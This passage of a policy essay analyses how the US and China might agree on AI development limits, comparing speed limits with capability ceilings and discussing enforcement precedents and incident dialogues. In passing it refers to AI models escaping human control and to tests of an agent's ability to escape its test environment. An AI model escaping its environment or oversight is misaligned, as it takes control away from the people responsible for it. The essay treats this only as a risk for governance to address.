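Amodei would begin with the democracies, which would coordinate their own pacing, keep advanced chips from China, and talk to Beijing while those controls stayed in place. He accepts that worldwide pacing "will require cooperation with China". The case for this order is that a lead gives the democracies room to slow down and controls give China a reason to negotiate.

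OpenAI floated a different sequence in May 2026. It supported a US-led governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. This would bring China in early, but on the least demanding subjects, and Beijing would still have to accept American leadership. The forum Altman proposed in July, which would reward countries for following its rules, would also be led by the United States.

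If The Brussels Times is right, this is a very bad time for China to accept a limit. The newspaper argues that a slowdown which bound China would "freeze the race while the American lead still exists". It adds that China is expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States, and that China therefore expects its position to improve.

The argument is right about some limits and wrong about others. Take the eight-month American lead from the earlier illustration, measured in months of progress at the normal pace:

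| Limit on both countries | What happens to China's eight-month lag |
|---|---|
| Both stop development | It stays at eight months until the freeze ends |
| Both halve their pace | It stays at eight months of progress, and China needs 16 months to reach today's American level |
| Neither may go beyond today's American level | China catches up in 8 to 13 months |

The lower figure in the last row assumes that China keeps its full pace. The higher one assumes that China has nothing new to learn from American developers once they stop, so its pace falls to 0.6 and it needs about 13 months (8 ÷ 0.6). Either way, a limit on speed preserves the American lead, while a ceiling on capability lets China catch up. China should therefore much prefer a ceiling, which would not restrict its developers for the first several months.

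Washington has the opposite preference, because a ceiling would give up the lead that Bessent insists on and that Amodei wants democracies to make as large as possible. This seems a deeper obstacle than which countries are invited. Negotiators could compromise on a ceiling that rises in steps as safeguards improve, as OpenAI has suggested for companies, but the country with more chips would pull ahead again after every step.

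Amodei's order also means that China would give up more by signing. If the democracies first secured the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, and then proposed an equal speed limit, they would be asking China to accept a gap up to three times as large as the present one. China would also have fewer alternatives by then, so it might sign anyway. But it could just as well devote all its efforts to developing its own chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei seeks, and complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

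There is a reasonable case for keeping the chip controls during talks, because if the United States lifted them first, it would have much less to offer in return for inspections. But for the offer to work, the United States would have to say what China could do to get the chips, and Congress is moving towards a ban that no Chinese safety measure would lift.

#### Why a follower might still want limits

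The most capable models are in American laboratories, so the first serious loss of control is more likely to begin there than in China. Chinese developers can't reduce that danger by being careful themselves. A rule that bound Anthropic and OpenAI would protect Chinese computers and power grids as well as American ones, which gives Beijing a selfish reason to want such a rule.

How strong that reason is depends on how likely Beijing thinks a disaster is. Suppose it values the freedom to catch up at 10 points, and a disaster that spread across borders would cost China 500. A limit is then worth accepting if it makes the disaster less likely by more than

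10 ÷ 500 = 2 percentage points

If the limit were a ceiling that let China catch up, China would lose only 2 points, and a reduction of more than 0.4 percentage points would be enough. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what numbers it would use. There are some signs that it takes the risk seriously. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The Fudan text also mentions reports that some AI models can attack critical infrastructure.

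Shared danger is a weaker reason for China to restrain its own open-weight models, because much of the harm from their misuse could fall on other countries.

#### Can a club make demands of a country it left out?

China Daily's complaint has merit, but countries sometimes adopt rules they did not write. More than 100 adopted a bank capital standard that a dozen had written, and China improved its bank supervision before it had a seat on the Basel Committee. At that time, however, Chinese banks wanted branches in New York and no rival committee existed. Chinese AI developers need Western customers less, and Beijing now has its own organisation in Shanghai.

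A club of democracies can still decide what may be sold in its own markets, but it can't reasonably expect Chinese regulators to police Chinese laboratories under rules they had no part in writing. The Basel Committee dealt with a milder version of this problem by asking non-members to help draft its general principles. An AI club could start testing its own companies immediately and invite Chinese officials to help write the rules on accidents, without giving China a veto over its other rules.

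### Could either government enforce a limit at home?

The Chinese government has more power over Chinese AI developers than the US government has over American ones. Rules in force since 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. Chinese regulators have also shown they will hurt a successful company. In 2021 they had the ride-hailing firm Didi removed from app stores days after it sold shares in New York, and a year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan. Moonshot would almost certainly hold back a model if the leadership wanted it to.

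But the existing rules deal largely with what chatbots tell the public, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore use a dangerous model inside its own laboratory without breaking these rules. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards and internet authorities want AI monitored because it may go beyond human control. A national safety framework published in September 2025 lists the same risk, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

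In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments organised by an industry association, which included a promise to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Few leading Chinese developers had published any safety results by 2025, so it is difficult to tell how well the firms have kept their commitments. Some of the others may have run tests and kept the results private, which would satisfy a promise to test but be no use to a treaty partner.

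An episode under the ozone treaty better shows how enforcement in China might work. China had promised to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. A few years later, factories in the east of the country were using it again because it was cheap and local officials did not stop them. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that global CFC-11 emissions were rising, and measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen sharply.

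So the central government could enforce a treaty once it was embarrassed and wanted to act, but it had not noticed the violations, or had not cared, until foreigners produced the evidence. They could gather that evidence without entering China because the gas drifted over the sea to their instruments. A training run leaves no such trace, so inspections inside the country matter much more for AI than they did for CFCs. China's draft export controls could help a little, since officials could examine some models before their developers deployed them abroad.

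Evaluators and journalists can find out a good deal about American developers, but no federal law lets the US government order them to slow down. A formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The president could sign a lesser agreement alone, but companies would not have to obey it unless Congress passed a law, and the next president could abandon it. China has already seen a change of administration end something much smaller, the official AI dialogue that the two governments first held in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

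### Smaller steps

Some Chinese and American researchers would start by cooperating on incidents because both countries benefit from avoiding a misunderstanding. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that either government could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for a deliberate attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the center's deputy director, Xiao (2026), calls for practical cooperation alongside competition.

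In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. American and Chinese officers have met under that agreement since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something useful.

The precedent also shows that either side can close a channel during a quarrel. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident may develop in hours, so a channel like this could fail just when the two countries need it.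 It would be safer to connect technical staff, such as the two countries' computer emergency teams, and have them exchange reports every week. They would then know whom to call and would notice if the other side stopped reporting.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the compute estimates, recommends joint guidelines and research on verification. Guidelines could give developers in both countries the same definition of an adequate test for, say, an agent's ability to escape its test environment. They would not be binding, but if Beijing later chose to turn them into law, it would have a text that its own experts had helped write. Research on verification seems even more valuable, because neither side can credibly promise a limit that the other can't check. The two countries could begin with problems they can work on without revealing secrets, such as how to prove that a cluster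 of chips is switched off.

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a better forum for this than the G7 because China is a member. The statement on human control should be easy to agree on, since Xi already uses nearly the same words. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on, because Trump has promised to resist global regulation and Beijing would have to let outsiders examine its companies' unreleased models.
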